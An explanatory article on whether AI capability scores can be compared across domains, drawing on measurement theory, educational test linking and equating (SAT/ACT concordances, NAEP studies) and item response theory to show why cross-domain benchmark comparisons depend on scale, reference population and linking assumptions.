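# Can AI capability levels be compared across modalities and task domains?

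## What does it mean to be as capable in one domain as in another?

"This model is as good at biology as that one is at programming" is a claim that compares AI capability levels across domains. Such claims are usually about general-purpose AI models, especially large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text (and often from images and sound) and can then answer questions, write programs or work through long tasks. Researchers test these models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. If one model gets 80% on a biology benchmark and another gets 60% on a programming benchmark, those two scores aren't enough to show that the first model is more capable in its domain.

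The two percentages cannot support that conclusion, because each depends on the questions as much as on the model. Suppose the programming benchmark has 100 problems, and the model solves 60 but fails the 25 hardest. Removing those 25 would raise its score from 60% to 80% without any change in the model. Scoring rules also affect the percentage. Blind guessing earns about 25% on a test with four options per question, but almost nothing on a test that requires a working program. The same percentage can also represent different levels of human performance. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) puts the average score of subject experts on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, at about 70%. On a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, 70% would be a poor result for most adults.

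### Capability, construct, domain and modality

A capability is what a system can do when it has suitable prompts and tools. Evaluators don't observe it directly but infer it from performance on tasks. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition under which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried", and it separates competence (having the capability) from performance (showing it on some occasion). This distinction matters when comparing domains. If evaluators let a model run its code during a programming test but give it only the question in biology, its programming score may be close to its competence while its biology score is well below it.

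A construct is the ability that a test's makers want to measure, as distinct from the score. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with the benchmark GSM8K. Its construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, its task is to answer grade-school word problems, and its metric is an exact match with the right answer. Any of these steps can go wrong. For example, the AIME, a school mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to handle by hand. A model's AIME score would therefore not predict how well it handles larger numbers, which language models struggle with.

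Construct validity is the degree to which a test score is good evidence about the construct, meaning the ability or trait the test is supposed to measure. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced benchmarks, and only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity. Among the articles that defined what they were measuring, nearly half used a contested definition. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that before anyone can ascribe a broad construct such as reasoning to a model based on a benchmark, they need a theory connecting that construct to other capabilities and to test results. A claim that compares capability across two domains needs this kind of support for each domain.

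A domain is a kind of task, such as mathematics, programming or cybersecurity. Domains have no natural boundaries. "Biology" covers both recalling what an enzyme does and planning an experiment, and a model may be much better at one than the other. A modality is the form in which information enters or leaves a system, such as text, images, speech or video. Domain and modality vary independently. A geometry problem belongs to mathematics whether it is a typed paragraph or a photographed diagram, and a model that solves the typed version may still fail on the photograph.

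### Scales and the statements they support

What we can conclude from two numbers depends on the kind of scale they are on. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, gave the classification that most social scientists still learn. An ordinal scale gives only an order. His example is the hardness of minerals, where a geologist can say that one mineral is harder than another, but not by how much. An interval scale also has equal steps. A difference of ten degrees Celsius is the same anywhere on the thermometer, so we can say how far one value is ahead of another. But the zero is a convention, so 20 degrees is not twice as warm as 10. Calendar dates work the same way. A ratio scale, such as length, weight or duration, also has a true zero, and only a ratio scale lets us say that one thing is twice as much as another.

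Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, call a numerical statement meaningful if and only if its truth stays the same under every permitted change of scale. Suppose the temperature peaked at 100 degrees Fahrenheit yesterday and 110 today, a ratio of 1.10. In Celsius the same peaks are 37.8 and 43.3, a ratio of 1.15, so whether today was "10% warmer" depends on the scale. Ratios of differences don't change. If three successive days reach 60, 79 and 99 degrees Fahrenheit, the first rise is 0.95 times the second in both Fahrenheit and Celsius.

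*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) sorts common AI measurements by the same scheme. Leaderboard position is ordinal, while training time and energy use are ratio quantities. Perrier's example of an interval scale is a hypothetical capability score from item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that predict success from a test-taker's ability and a question's difficulty. A model's capabilities are therefore harder to measure on a strong scale than its training time or energy use.

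People often treat numbers as having more structure than they do. Leaderboards routinely average marks out of ten as though the steps between marks were equal, and according to *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026), this can reverse estimated effects even with more data. There is little evidence so far for a ratio scale of AI ability. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) uses a reference model to rate the difficulty of test items, and argues that if its ability scores form a ratio scale, changing the reference should change only the unit, like converting kelvin to rankine (the absolute scale with Fahrenheit-sized degrees). The scores of twelve AI models correlated at 0.985 or higher across three references. But Celsius and Fahrenheit readings also correlate perfectly, although their zeros differ, so a high correlation cannot show that a scale has a true zero, and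 the paper offers the figure only as a check on whether a ratio scale is possible.

Statisticians have long disputed how strictly to apply these categories. Velleman and Wilkinson object to using them to guide data analysis in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*. Stevens himself granted that averaging ordinal data, though improper, often leads to useful results. The categories are more useful for checking claims than for ruling out calculations.

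Comparing capabilities across domains also requires the two scales to be tied together, so that one cannot be shifted without the other. The semanticist van Rooij, in *Measurement, and interadjective comparisons*, analyzes sentences of the form "x is P-er than y is Q". One table can be longer than another is wide because length and width share a zero and a unit, but the scales in "John is taller than Mary is smart" share neither. AI claims can have the same defect. Suppose model A scores 70 on an interval scale for biology, model B scores 60 on an interval scale for programming, and each scale has its own arbitrary zero. Subtracting 20 from every biology score preserves every comparison within biology but puts A at 50, below B. By the test of Suppes and Zinnes, the claim that A is better at biology than B is at programming therefore has no meaning unless something ties the two scales together.

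Economists face this problem when they ask whether one action benefits John more than another benefits Mary. Van Rooij borrows their approach of putting pairs on a single scale. His pairs combine a person and an adjective, while here they would combine a system and a domain. He also points out that such a scale can support "more than" without supporting "five times as much as".

### Five readings of "equally capable"

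People who call a system equally capable in two domains may have any of at least five ties in mind.

Equal capability can mean the **same standing in a reference population**, the group of people or AI models whose results a score is compared with. By this definition, a model that outscores 90% of other models in biology and 90% of them in programming is equally capable in both. Similarly, to adapt van Rooij's example, a baby can be heavier relative to other babies than a three-year-old is relative to other three-year-olds. The result may change if a different group is used. Romero and colleagues complain that "human level" often refers to whichever people were easiest to recruit.

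**Same value on a statistical index.** A model is equally capable in biology and programming if it scores the same, say 150, on two indexes that share a scale, one computed from many biology benchmarks and the other from many programming benchmarks. Such indexes try to separate a model's capability from the difficulty of the tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does this by placing both on one numerical scale, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, is a score of this type. An index that gives each model only one number cannot show whether the model is more capable in one domain than in another.

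By the standard of **same human time**, a model is equally capable in both domains if it completes half of the biology tasks that take a biologist four hours and half of the programming tasks that take a programmer four hours. Hours are a real common unit and form a ratio scale, but what they measure about the AI is less certain. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) warns that equal multiples of human time may not mean the same thing if the relation between human time and difficulty for AI changes along the scale. That relation could just as well change from one domain to another.

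**Same rarity among people.** A model is equally capable in biology and programming if, in each, it can solve problems that one adult in 1,000 can solve. Unlike standing, rarity grades the tasks themselves. Someone can beat 99% of the population on an easy test by avoiding one careless slip, without doing anything that few people can do. Romero and colleagues, who build scales of this kind, compare them to horsepower, a unit that can describe both a mill and a light bulb.

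If equal capability means equal consequences in the world, one model's help with biology matches another's skill at breaking into computers when each would add the same expected harm or the same economic value. This definition measures much more than the model, because harm also depends on who uses it and how well the targets defend themselves. It also requires a scale of severity. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) examines whether existing safety benchmarks have such scales and whether those scales support more than a ranking of harms.

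These readings can give very different answers. In a hypothetical case, a model completes half of the programming tasks that take a professional eight hours, and one adult in 200 could do those tasks. In biology, it completes half of the tasks that take a specialist two hours, but these require techniques that only one adult in 20,000 has learned. The model is four times as capable in programming by human time, but a hundred times as capable in biology by rarity. If it also ranks third among the same twenty models in each domain, it is equally capable in both by standing. More testing would not resolve the disagreement, because all of these measurements are correct, so anyone who compares capability across domains has to say which reading they mean.

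### Three comparisons that people confuse

To compare two models in one domain, we can give them the same test, so both face questions of the same difficulty, and an ordinal scale is enough to show which is better. But Perrier notes that if each model beats the other on some tasks, a single order from worse to better may not exist. The result can also depend on the statistical method. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, point out that two models with the same accuracy can receive different ability estimates under IRT, because a mistake on one question may be more informative than a mistake on another.

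When we compare one model's scores across two domains, the difficulty of the tests doesn't cancel out as it does when two models take the same test. Suppose a model scores 80% in biology and 60% in programming, while other models average 85% and 40% on the same two tests. The model compares better with the others in programming, even though its raw score there is lower. A related mistake is to conclude that a model is better at programming than at biology because it leads its rivals by more in programming, since the size of a lead depends on the rivals.

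The claim about biology and programming at the head of this section compares two models in two domains, so both the model and the test vary. No number of results from within each domain can establish it. If A beats B at both biology and programming, we still can't infer how A's biology compares with B's programming. But if A is as capable at biology as at programming on one of the five readings, and A beats B at programming on that same reading, then A is better at biology than B is at programming. The difficulty lies entirely in establishing the comparison across domains. Educational testing has a family of methods for relating scores on different tests, known as linking, and most attempts to establish such a comparison for AI resemble one of them.

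### Who relies on these claims

Forecasters compare capability across domains when they use the pace of progress in programming as a guide to progress in another field. This requires at least an interval scale, because pace is a difference in capability divided by time. Buyers want to know how much capability they get for their money. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) estimates one capability number per model from all the available benchmark scores to build a quality-adjusted price index for AI services. Such a number suits a buyer with varied work better than one who needs only legal drafting.

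Perrier argues that regulators need standardized measures of risk and reliability for high-stakes uses such as medical diagnosis and large-scale trading, where the tasks have little in common. AI developers face the hardest version of this comparison in their safety frameworks, which set capability thresholds, or levels of dangerous capability that call for stronger safeguards, in domains as far apart as biology and cybersecurity. A reader who sees two such thresholds together may assume they mark equal danger. That is a claim about consequences, but the tests behind the thresholds measure success on tasks.

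## When can scores on two different tests be treated as equivalent?

A college that accepts either of two entrance exams has to decide which score on one matches a given score on the other. Educational testers have worked on versions of this problem since the First World War, and their linking methods are an obvious starting point for relating an AI model's biology score to its programming score. But these methods can produce a conversion table from any two sets of scores, so being able to make a table isn't evidence that it should be used.

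### Predicting, aligning and equating

In *Linking and Equating*, Holland and Dorans (2006) distinguish links that predict one score from another, links that align two scales, and links that equate two forms of a test. Moses (2025) updates their account in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*.

Suppose a large group of people takes two tests, A and B. Scores on test A have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation (SD, the usual measure of spread) of 10. Scores on test B have a mean of 30 and an SD of 15. The correlation between the two sets of scores, r, is 0.8, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one.

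Prediction looks for the best guess of a person's score on B given their score x on A. The standard method is linear regression:

y = μY + r(σY/σX)(x − μX)

Here μX and σX are the mean and SD of the test we start from, and μY and σY are those of the test we want to reach. Someone with 60 on A gets a predicted 30 + 0.8 × 1.5 × 10 = 42 on B, but predicting A from a B score of 42 gives 56.4 instead of 60. Regression moves every prediction toward the mean, whether we predict B from A or A from B, because a high score on one test is partly luck and partly skill that the other test doesn't measure. The predicted B scores also vary less than the real ones, with an SD of 12 instead of 15.

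Scale aligning has a different goal, which is to make the two sets of scores have the same distribution. The linear version drops r from the formula:

y = μY + (σY/σX)(x − μX)

The linear rule maps a score on A to the score on B that lies the same number of standard deviations from the mean. If 60 on A and 45 on B are each one standard deviation above their test's mean, they map to each other. The equipercentile rule matches percentile ranks instead. If 84% of the group score 60 or less on A, then 60 maps to the score that 84% of the group don't exceed on B. The two rules agree when the score distributions have the same shape. If the shapes differ, for example because test B is so easy that scores pile up near the top, the equipercentile rule preserves people's ranks but the linear rule may not.

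Equating uses these same alignment formulas, but it requires the tests to be forms of a single test, built to one specification and differing in difficulty only by accident. New editions of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, are the standard example. After equating, a score from one edition can replace a score from another for any purpose. No formula can make scores interchangeable in this way if the tests don't meet the requirement. Hanson, Harris and colleagues (2001), in *Suggestions for the Evaluation and Use of Concordance Results*, point out that one can always match two distributions almost perfectly in one population, however unrelated the two scores are. For example, we could align people's shoe sizes with their house numbers.

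### What equating requires

Holland and Dorans list five requirements, one of which is that both forms measure the same construct. Otherwise, people will do better on whichever form suits their strengths, and no conversion can correct for that. Each form can still cover a mix of skills. In a simulation by Lin and Dorans, 80-question tests covered two subjects in proportions of 4:1, 1:4 or 3:2. When two tests had the same proportions, the conversion between their scores was the same for every group of simulated pupils, even if abilities in the two subjects were only weakly correlated. When the proportions differed, the conversion varied between groups, by an amount that depended on the strength of that correlation. Dorans, Lin and colleagues (2014) later derived this result mathematically in *The Invariance of Latent and Observed Linking Functions*. So a programming benchmark that is one-fifth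 database problems can have an equated successor, provided the successor is also one-fifth database problems.

Equal reliability means that chance affects both forms by the same amount. *Technical Aspects of Links*, a chapter of the National Research Council's report *Uncommon Measures* (1999), repeats testers' lore that if reliability differs, candidates who expect to do badly should pick the less reliable form. Suppose the pass mark is 70 and a candidate's true level is 60. If chance errors have a standard deviation of 5, the candidate has about a 2% chance of passing, but with a standard deviation of 10 the chance is 16%. Moses adds that reliability should be high as well as equal. A 30-question benchmark and a 3,000-question benchmark will usually not be equally reliable, even if their questions are of the same kind.

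Symmetry requires that converting a score from A to B and back returns the original score. Regression doesn't meet this requirement, so the choice of scale can change who ranks higher. Suppose Ann scores 60 on test A and Bob scores 43 on test B. A college that uses regression to convert Ann's score to the B scale gives her 42 and prefers Bob, while one that uses it to convert Bob's score to the A scale gives him about 57 and prefers Ann.

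The fourth requirement, equity, is the hardest to meet. For people at any given level of ability, the choice of form must make no difference to their average score or to the whole spread of scores they might get. Hanson and colleagues cite a proof by the psychometrician Frederic Lord that equity can't hold exactly unless the forms are parallel (interchangeable as they stand) or both perfectly reliable. Parallel forms need no conversion and perfectly reliable tests don't exist, so any conversion that testers need in practice is only approximately equitable. Moses therefore treats the requirements as ideals to aim for. Where equity fails badly, people can gain points by choosing one test over another. California once considered letting school districts choose among several linked commercial tests and giving money to schools that scored well. According to the National Research Council, many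 people feared that districts would pick whichever test best fitted their curriculum, and the state eventually chose one test for everyone. An AI developer that can choose which of two linked benchmarks to report has much the same incentive.

Population invariance requires the link between two tests' scores to be the same whichever group testers use to compute it. Otherwise, a person's converted score depends partly on who else was in the study.

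Moses also lists equal conditions of measurement as a requirement, including instructions, timing, scoring and permitted aids. Small changes in these conditions can add up. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which surveys what US pupils know, changed several details of its reading test in 1984, and its 1986 results showed large losses among 9- and 17-year-olds. The National Research Council reports that follow-up studies found many very small effects, none of which could explain the drop alone. Moses also cites studies in which school mathematics questions were harder on a screen than on paper, although reviews find that the two versions of a test are comparable more often than not. When testing AI models, the conditions to keep equal include tools and prompts.

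### A link that changes with the group

In the example of the invented tests, population invariance can fail without any sign in the overall results. Suppose the group has two equal halves that match exactly on test A, each with a mean of 50 and an SD of 10. On test B, the first half averages 36 and the second half 24, each with an SD of 13.75. Perhaps only the first half studied B's subject at school. The whole group still has a mean of 30 and an SD of 15 on B, so 60 on A still maps to 45 on B.

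If we compute the link separately in each half, 60 on A maps to 36 + 13.75 = 49.75 in the first half and 24 + 13.75 = 37.75 in the second. The overall answer of 45 isn't midway between these because the gap between the halves adds to the overall spread of B, which makes the overall line steeper than either separate line.

Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, introduced a measure of this kind of disagreement, the root-mean-square difference (RMSD). In the form given by von Davier and Liu (2006), in *Population Invariance of Test Equating and Linking*, it is

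RMSD(x) = √( Σ wj [yj(x) − y(x)]² ) / σY

where yj(x) is the converted score from group j's own link, y(x) is the one from the overall link, and wj is the weight of group j, usually its share of the population. In the example, the two groups' answers differ from the overall answer by 4.75 and 7.25 points. The RMSD at a score of 60 is therefore √(½ × 4.75² + ½ × 7.25²) / 15, or about 0.41 SD.

That is a large error. Someone in the second half who scores 60 on A is credited with 45 on B, but people with the same rank in that half score only 37.75 on B. The RMSD understates the disagreement in one respect. Moses relays a suggestion by Kolen and Brennan to compare the groups directly with each other, and here they are 12 points apart, or 0.8 SD. An evaluator who didn't split the group this way would miss this disagreement, because the overall link still matches the two distributions.

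### Where a comparison between domains fits

Scale aligning covers several kinds of link that fall short of equating. One is calibration, which relates tests of the same construct that differ in reliability or difficulty, such as a short screening test and the full version, and often relies on item response theory. Moses avoids the term "calibration" because testers use it in more than one sense, and uses "vertical scaling" for the variant that links tests for different school grades. These links can be shaky even within a single subject, because pupils improve fastest on whatever their teachers are covering that year, so measured growth depends on which topics the tests emphasize.

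Concordance relates tests of similar but not identical constructs through a table that matches scores that the same share of one group reaches. Battery scaling puts tests of different abilities on one score scale by using the same reference population for all of them. The makers of the SAT did this when they revised its scales, setting both the Verbal and Math sections to a mean of 500 and an SD of 110 in the reference group. A student with 610 on each section is one SD above that group's mean in each, but the equal scores don't show that she reads as well as she does mathematics in any other sense. Dorans (1999), in *Correspondences Between ACT and SAT I Scores*, states that scaling one section to the other does not make the scores exchangeable.

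A link between AI scores in two domains can be battery scaling at best. Biology and programming, for example, are different constructs, which rules out equating and calibration. Concordance needs constructs similar enough that one score can serve as a rough substitute for the other, and a biology score can't do that for a programming score. The simulation with mixed subjects supports the same conclusion. Two tests from different domains are its extreme case, since one test measures only the first skill and the other only the second. Whether the link between them holds for a new group then depends on whether the two skills correlate in that group as they did in the original group.

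Battery scaling requires the tests to have a common reference population. If one set of models took the biology benchmark and a quite different set took the programming benchmark, matching the two score distributions is what the National Research Council calls moderation. It considers this the weakest form of linking, suitable only for very general comparisons.

When the condition does hold, battery scaling can show that a model is equally capable in two domains only in the sense that it has the same standing in that population in both.

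Agreeing on the population doesn't completely determine the scale either. The SAT sections have equal standard deviations (SDs), so a 50-point lead is the same fraction of the group's spread in both. The ACT's component tests share a target mean of 18, but its makers let the SDs differ because they wanted measurement error to be constant along each scale. Equal leads on two ACT tests can therefore be different fractions of the group's spread.

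Adding the scores of a battery together makes the result depend on the population in another way. The variance (squared SD) of a sum of two scores includes twice their covariance, which measures how the scores vary together. Suppose two tests each have an SD of 10. If they correlate at 0.8, their sum has an SD of 19.0, and someone 20 points above the average total is 1.05 SDs above it. If the correlation falls to 0.4, the SD of the sum is 16.7, and the same person is 1.20 SDs above average. This happens even if neither test changes and each is carefully equated. Moses therefore recommends that testing programs maintain the scale of a composite directly. Averages of AI scores across several domains have the same problem if newer models are more specialized than older ones.

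### Collecting the data

The simplest way to link two tests is to have one group take both. This needs the fewest people and shows directly how the two scores correlate. But people get tired, may pick up hints from the first test, and may learn something if weeks pass between the two. Testers can check for these effects by having half the group take the tests in the opposite order.

In an equivalent-groups design, testers split a large group at random and give each half a different test. Each person takes only one test, but the samples must be larger because chance differences between the halves affect the result. Testers also can't calculate the correlation between the tests, since nobody has both scores.

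The third design uses an anchor test, a short extra test that two different groups both take. Suppose one group averages 50 (SD 10) on test A and another averages 45 (SD 15) on test B. Matching the groups directly maps 60 on A to 60 on B, because each is one SD above its mean. But suppose the first group averages 20 on the anchor and the second averages 24, each with an SD of 4. The second group is evidently more able. We can link A to the anchor in the first group, where 60 corresponds to 24, and then link the anchor to B in the second group, where 24 corresponds to 45. The direct match was 15 points too high because it didn't account for the second group's greater ability, which made B look easier than it is.

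A short anchor test can link two longer tests only if it covers the same content as both, like a miniature version of each. That is feasible for two algebra exams, but it is hard to imagine such an anchor for a biology exam and a programming exam. Linking tests from different domains therefore requires test-takers who have taken both.

### How closely must two tests be related?

Dorans asks how much a score on one test tells us about a score on another. If we know nothing about a person, our best guess for their score on B is the mean, and the typical size of our error is the SD of B. If we know their score on A and use regression, the SD of our errors shrinks by a factor of √(1 − r²). The reduction in uncertainty is therefore

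1 − √(1 − r²)

To cut the uncertainty by half, √(1 − r²) must equal 0.5, which requires a correlation (r) of about 0.87. A moderate correlation of 0.5, which many social scientists would consider a good result, removes only 13% of the uncertainty.

Dorans suggests that a score is unlikely to be a valid substitute for another if it can't remove at least half the uncertainty about it, while admitting that any cutoff is arbitrary. This standard is still not very demanding. If a score removed exactly half the uncertainty about test B, which has an SD of 15, the prediction errors would have an SD of 7.5, and about one person in twenty would score more than 15 points away from the prediction.

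People who use concordance tables take the matching score as their guess instead of using regression. Moses gives the corresponding formula for a linear alignment, 1 − √(2(1 − r)). A 50% reduction then needs a correlation of 0.875. At a correlation of 0.5 the reduction is zero, and below that the matching score is a worse guess than the average. The table below applies both formulas to correlations that Dorans reports for 103,525 students who took both the SAT and the ACT between 1994 and 1996. The fourth row comes from the National Research Council and covers 596 Virginia pupils who took two commercial mathematics tests.

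| Pair of scores | Correlation | Reduction using regression | Reduction using the matching score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT total and ACT Composite | 0.92 | 61% | 60% |
| SAT Math and ACT Math | 0.89 | 54% | 53% |
| SAT Verbal and ACT Reading | 0.83 | 44% | 42% |
| Two commercial mathematics tests, grade 8 | 0.81 | 41% | 38% |
| SAT Math and ACT Science | about 0.75 | 34% | 29% |

Dorans accepts a concordance for the first two pairs but recommends only prediction for SAT Verbal and ACT Reading. The Virginia result is more surprising because the two tests fall short of his criterion even though both were presented as measures of eighth-grade mathematics. Two tests nominally of the same subject can differ enough that neither should replace the other.

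A high correlation isn't sufficient either. In the invented example with two halves, suppose test A predicts test B perfectly within each half. The correlation across the whole group is then 0.92, as high as that between the SAT and the ACT, and it passes Dorans's test easily. But the link differs by 12 points between the halves. A link needs to pass both the correlation test and the RMSD test because they measure different things.

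The correlation also depends on who takes the tests. Dorans notes that among students who score 750 or more out of 800 on SAT Math, even two editions of that same test would correlate too weakly to pass. Similarly, benchmarks will tend to correlate more strongly across AI models ranging from tiny to the largest than among the few leading models alone.

### The SAT and the ACT

US colleges accept both the ACT and the SAT, so many people want to convert scores between them. The organizations that run the exams, ACT and the College Board, published joint concordance tables based on nearly 600,000 students who finished high school in 2017 and had taken both (ACT, 2018). In ACT's version, a Composite score of 28 out of 36 corresponds to an SAT total of 1310 out of 1600, with 1300 to 1320 as the matching range.

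Despite the huge sample, ACT states that the tables do not equate the scores, and that a converted score doesn't perfectly predict how a student would do on the other exam. The College Board, in *SAT and ACT Comparison*, tells users to read matching scores as the same rank within a group of students who take both exams at about the same time. It also warns against converting averages or medians. A school's average doesn't show how its scores are spread, and because the conversion isn't linear, converting the average can give a different result from converting each student's score and then averaging.

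The link also fails population invariance. Moses reports that an earlier concordance between the two totals differed for men and women and across racial and ethnic groups. This is largely because mathematics made up half of the SAT total but only a quarter of the ACT total. A group that is relatively strong in mathematics therefore does better on the SAT than the concordance predicts from its ACT scores. This is the same problem of unequal mixtures as in the simulation.

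Such tables also go out of date. In Dorans's concordance from the mid-1990s, 18 on ACT Math corresponded to 440 on SAT Math, but in the 2018 table it corresponds to 500. The College Board had redesigned the SAT in 2016 and the students were different too, so nobody can tell from the tables alone how much each change contributed. Anyone still using the old table would be off by 60 points, more than half a standard deviation in Dorans's sample.

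The exams have since changed again. According to the Arizona Department of Education's *ACT Enhancements* (2025), the new ACT Composite combines only English, mathematics and reading, without science. Mathematics now makes up a third of the score instead of a quarter, but both versions are called "Composite" on score reports. ACT still lists the 2018 table as current and expects a new joint study in 2027.

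### Linking state and commercial tests

In the 1990s, US policymakers wanted to compare pupils who had taken different state and commercial tests, preferably without giving them all a new test. The National Research Council reviewed earlier attempts to link such tests.

The largest linking study was the Anchor Test Study of the early 1970s, which Congress requested. Researchers linked eight commercial reading tests that made up almost 90% of those used in the states. They tested 200,000 pupils to set national norms and gave pairs of tests to 21 further samples of about 5,000 pupils each. The linked tests gave comparable scores for vocabulary and reading comprehension. The relationships between tests were similar for boys and girls but differed across racial groups. By the time the results came out, publishers had changed the tests, so the tables for converting scores were obsolete.

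Later links worked better for large groups than for individuals. In North Carolina, researchers gave 2,824 pupils questions from both the state mathematics test and NAEP. The resulting link predicted statewide NAEP averages with only modest error, but the researchers had to adjust it by 0.1 to 0.2 SD for different ethnic groups, which made it unsuitable for predicting an individual pupil's score. In a 1998 study of four states, the 95% confidence interval for a single pupil's linked score was almost two SDs wide. For a pupil who seems exactly average, that interval runs roughly from the 16th to the 84th percentile, so the linked score gives little information about that pupil. Linked averages can be unreliable too. When another researcher linked four states' tests to NAEP by matching distributions, the links varied from state to state by 0.18 to 0.6 SD.

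A statistically precise link between two tests' scores can still be misleading. Researchers gave 8,239 applicants for US military service both the armed forces' aptitude test and a NAEP survey, and a statistical check found the link accurate to about 0.02 SD. However, they had told the applicants that nothing depended on the NAEP survey. If the applicants didn't try as hard on it, the link reflects that difference in effort as well as ability, and a larger sample would not remove the error.

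An accurate link between two tests can become inaccurate if only one of them has consequences. In Kentucky and North Carolina, scores rose somewhat more on the state tests than on NAEP. The National Research Council explains that teaching gradually aligns with a test that has consequences, so each new class finds it easier, while NAEP, which has no consequences for schools, stays about as hard as before. A conversion table from the first year then overestimates how well later pupils would do on NAEP. The same can happen to a link between two AI benchmarks if developers train their models with only one of them in mind.

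### When the test-takers are AI models

The single-group design is far more practical with AI models than with pupils, because the same model can take a hundred benchmarks. Evaluators can start the model afresh for each test, so it doesn't get tired or pick up hints from the previous one. However, it is hard to find enough models that differ from one another and will still be relevant next year.

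Small samples make the link between two tests less precise. If two random groups of n test-takers each take one test, the standard error of a linear link at the average score is √(2/n) SDs, which is 0.02 SD with 5,000 pupils per group but 0.32 SD with 20 models per group. If a single group takes both tests, the standard error falls to √(2(1 − r)/n), where r is the correlation between the two sets of scores, because each model serves as its own comparison. For 20 models and a correlation of 0.9, that is 0.10 SD, which might be tolerable near the average. At the top of the scale, where people most want to compare models, the equipercentile rule relies on only one or two models, and the linear rule assumes that the relationship is still linear.

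These formulas also treat every model as an independent case. Models from one developer often share training data and methods, and some are smaller or later versions of others. Suppose the 20 models come from four developers, five from each, and that models from the same developer tend to do relatively better in the same domain, with a correlation of 0.5 in the size of that advantage. The 20 models then provide about as much information as seven unrelated ones, and the standard error rises from 0.10 to 0.17 SD. Testing more models from the same four developers would help much less than adding a fifth developer.

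It is also unclear what population the models should represent. A testing company can define its population as all students who finish high school in a given year and check how far its sample differs from that population. For AI, the reference population is usually just the models someone has tested. If a developer releases ten small variants of one model and an evaluator adds them all, the means and SDs shift, and every other model's standing changes.

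The most serious problem is probably that new models replace old ones so quickly. Testers have to redo their concordances even for high-school graduates, who change little from year to year. A new generation of AI models can score far above the old one in every domain, and by different amounts in each. Suppose the two halves in the invented example are last year's and this year's models, and developers put most of their effort between the two into the skill that test B measures. A score of 60 on A then maps to 37.75 on B among the old models and to 49.75 among the new. Each conversion is correct for its own group, but we can't use either to predict the conversion for next year's models.

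If an evaluator keeps the old reference population, new models soon score above nearly all of it and the scale stops separating them. Updating the population avoids this, but then a model's standing falls even though the model hasn't changed. School testing programs avoid this choice by equating each new form of a test to earlier ones, so that the scale keeps its meaning as the students change. But equating maintains a scale within one subject. It doesn't keep biology scores comparable to programming scores, because that comparison was based on the reference population.

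Battery scaling of AI scores can still be useful if its makers publish the list of models and the date, and readers treat the result as a statement about that list. Evaluators can also test the link between domains with little extra work by recomputing it without each developer's models in turn, and again with only the newest models. If a score of 60 in biology matches 45 in programming every time, there is some reason to think the comparison holds beyond the original list. If the matching programming score varies between 38 and 50, the difference between domains depends mostly on which models are in the sample.

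## Can results from many AI benchmarks be put on one scale?

Battery scaling requires every model to take the same tests, but AI models rarely do. Developers stop running old benchmarks once their models score close to 100%, and a weak model from 2023 would score close to zero on many newer ones. Item response theory (IRT) can work with incomplete results. Epoch AI uses a method based on IRT to combine dozens of benchmarks into one index, and publishes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity on a matching scale. The matching scale encourages readers to compare scores across domains, which raw percentages can't support.

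### Ability, difficulty and slope

IRT places test-takers and questions on the same scale. Each test-taker has an ability θ, and each question has a difficulty b and a slope a. In a common version, the chance of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. With a slope of 1, the chance is 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty, 88% when it is two units above, and 27% when it is one unit below. The curve is logistic, an S-shape that is steepest in the middle and flattens toward 0 and 100%, so extra ability makes the most difference on questions that are neither too easy nor too hard for the test-taker.

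The slope measures how sharply a question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. With a slope of 3, a test-taker whose ability is one unit above the question's difficulty has a 95% chance of answering correctly, and one whose ability is one unit below has a 5% chance. With a slope near zero, everyone has about the same chance, so we learn almost nothing about ability from the answer.

The formula is easier to use in reverse with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The natural logarithm of the odds is a(θ − b). A 73% success rate means odds of about 2.7 to 1, whose logarithm is about 1, so with a slope of 1 the test-taker's ability is about one unit above the question's difficulty.

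The abilities, difficulties and slopes are all unknown at the start, so a computer searches for the combination of values that best reproduces all the results. A question counts as hard if test-takers who do well on other questions often fail it, so no expert has to judge its difficulty.

### Connecting separate tests

The same formula can connect two benchmarks through a model that was tested on both. Suppose both benchmarks have a slope of 1, and model X scores 73% on the first and 50% on the second. X's ability is then one unit above the first benchmark's difficulty and equal to the second's, so the second is one unit harder. Model Y is tested only on the first and scores 50%, which puts it one unit below X. Model Z is tested only on the second and scores 73%, which puts it one unit above X. We can therefore place Z two units above Y, even though they have no benchmark in common. We can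 also predict that Y would score 27% on the second benchmark.

Shared questions can connect tests when the test-takers differ. Suppose two groups of researchers analyze different tests that have two questions in common. The first group estimates the difficulties of these questions as −1 and 1, and the second group estimates them as 3 and 7. The questions are identical, so only the scales differ, and multiplying the first group's numbers by 2 and adding 5 converts them to the second group's scale. An ability of 0.5 in the first analysis is therefore an ability of 6 in the second.

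Both methods assume that a test-taker has the same ability on both tests. If the first benchmark in the example covers biology and the second covers programming, X's lower score on the second could mean that the programming benchmark is harder or that X is worse at programming. An IRT model with one ability per test-taker always treats the lower score as a sign of a harder benchmark. Adding more AI models doesn't remove the ambiguity, because the programming benchmark's estimated difficulty then reflects how a typical model does at programming compared with biology. If every AI model were bad at programming, the analysis would rate programming benchmarks as hard.

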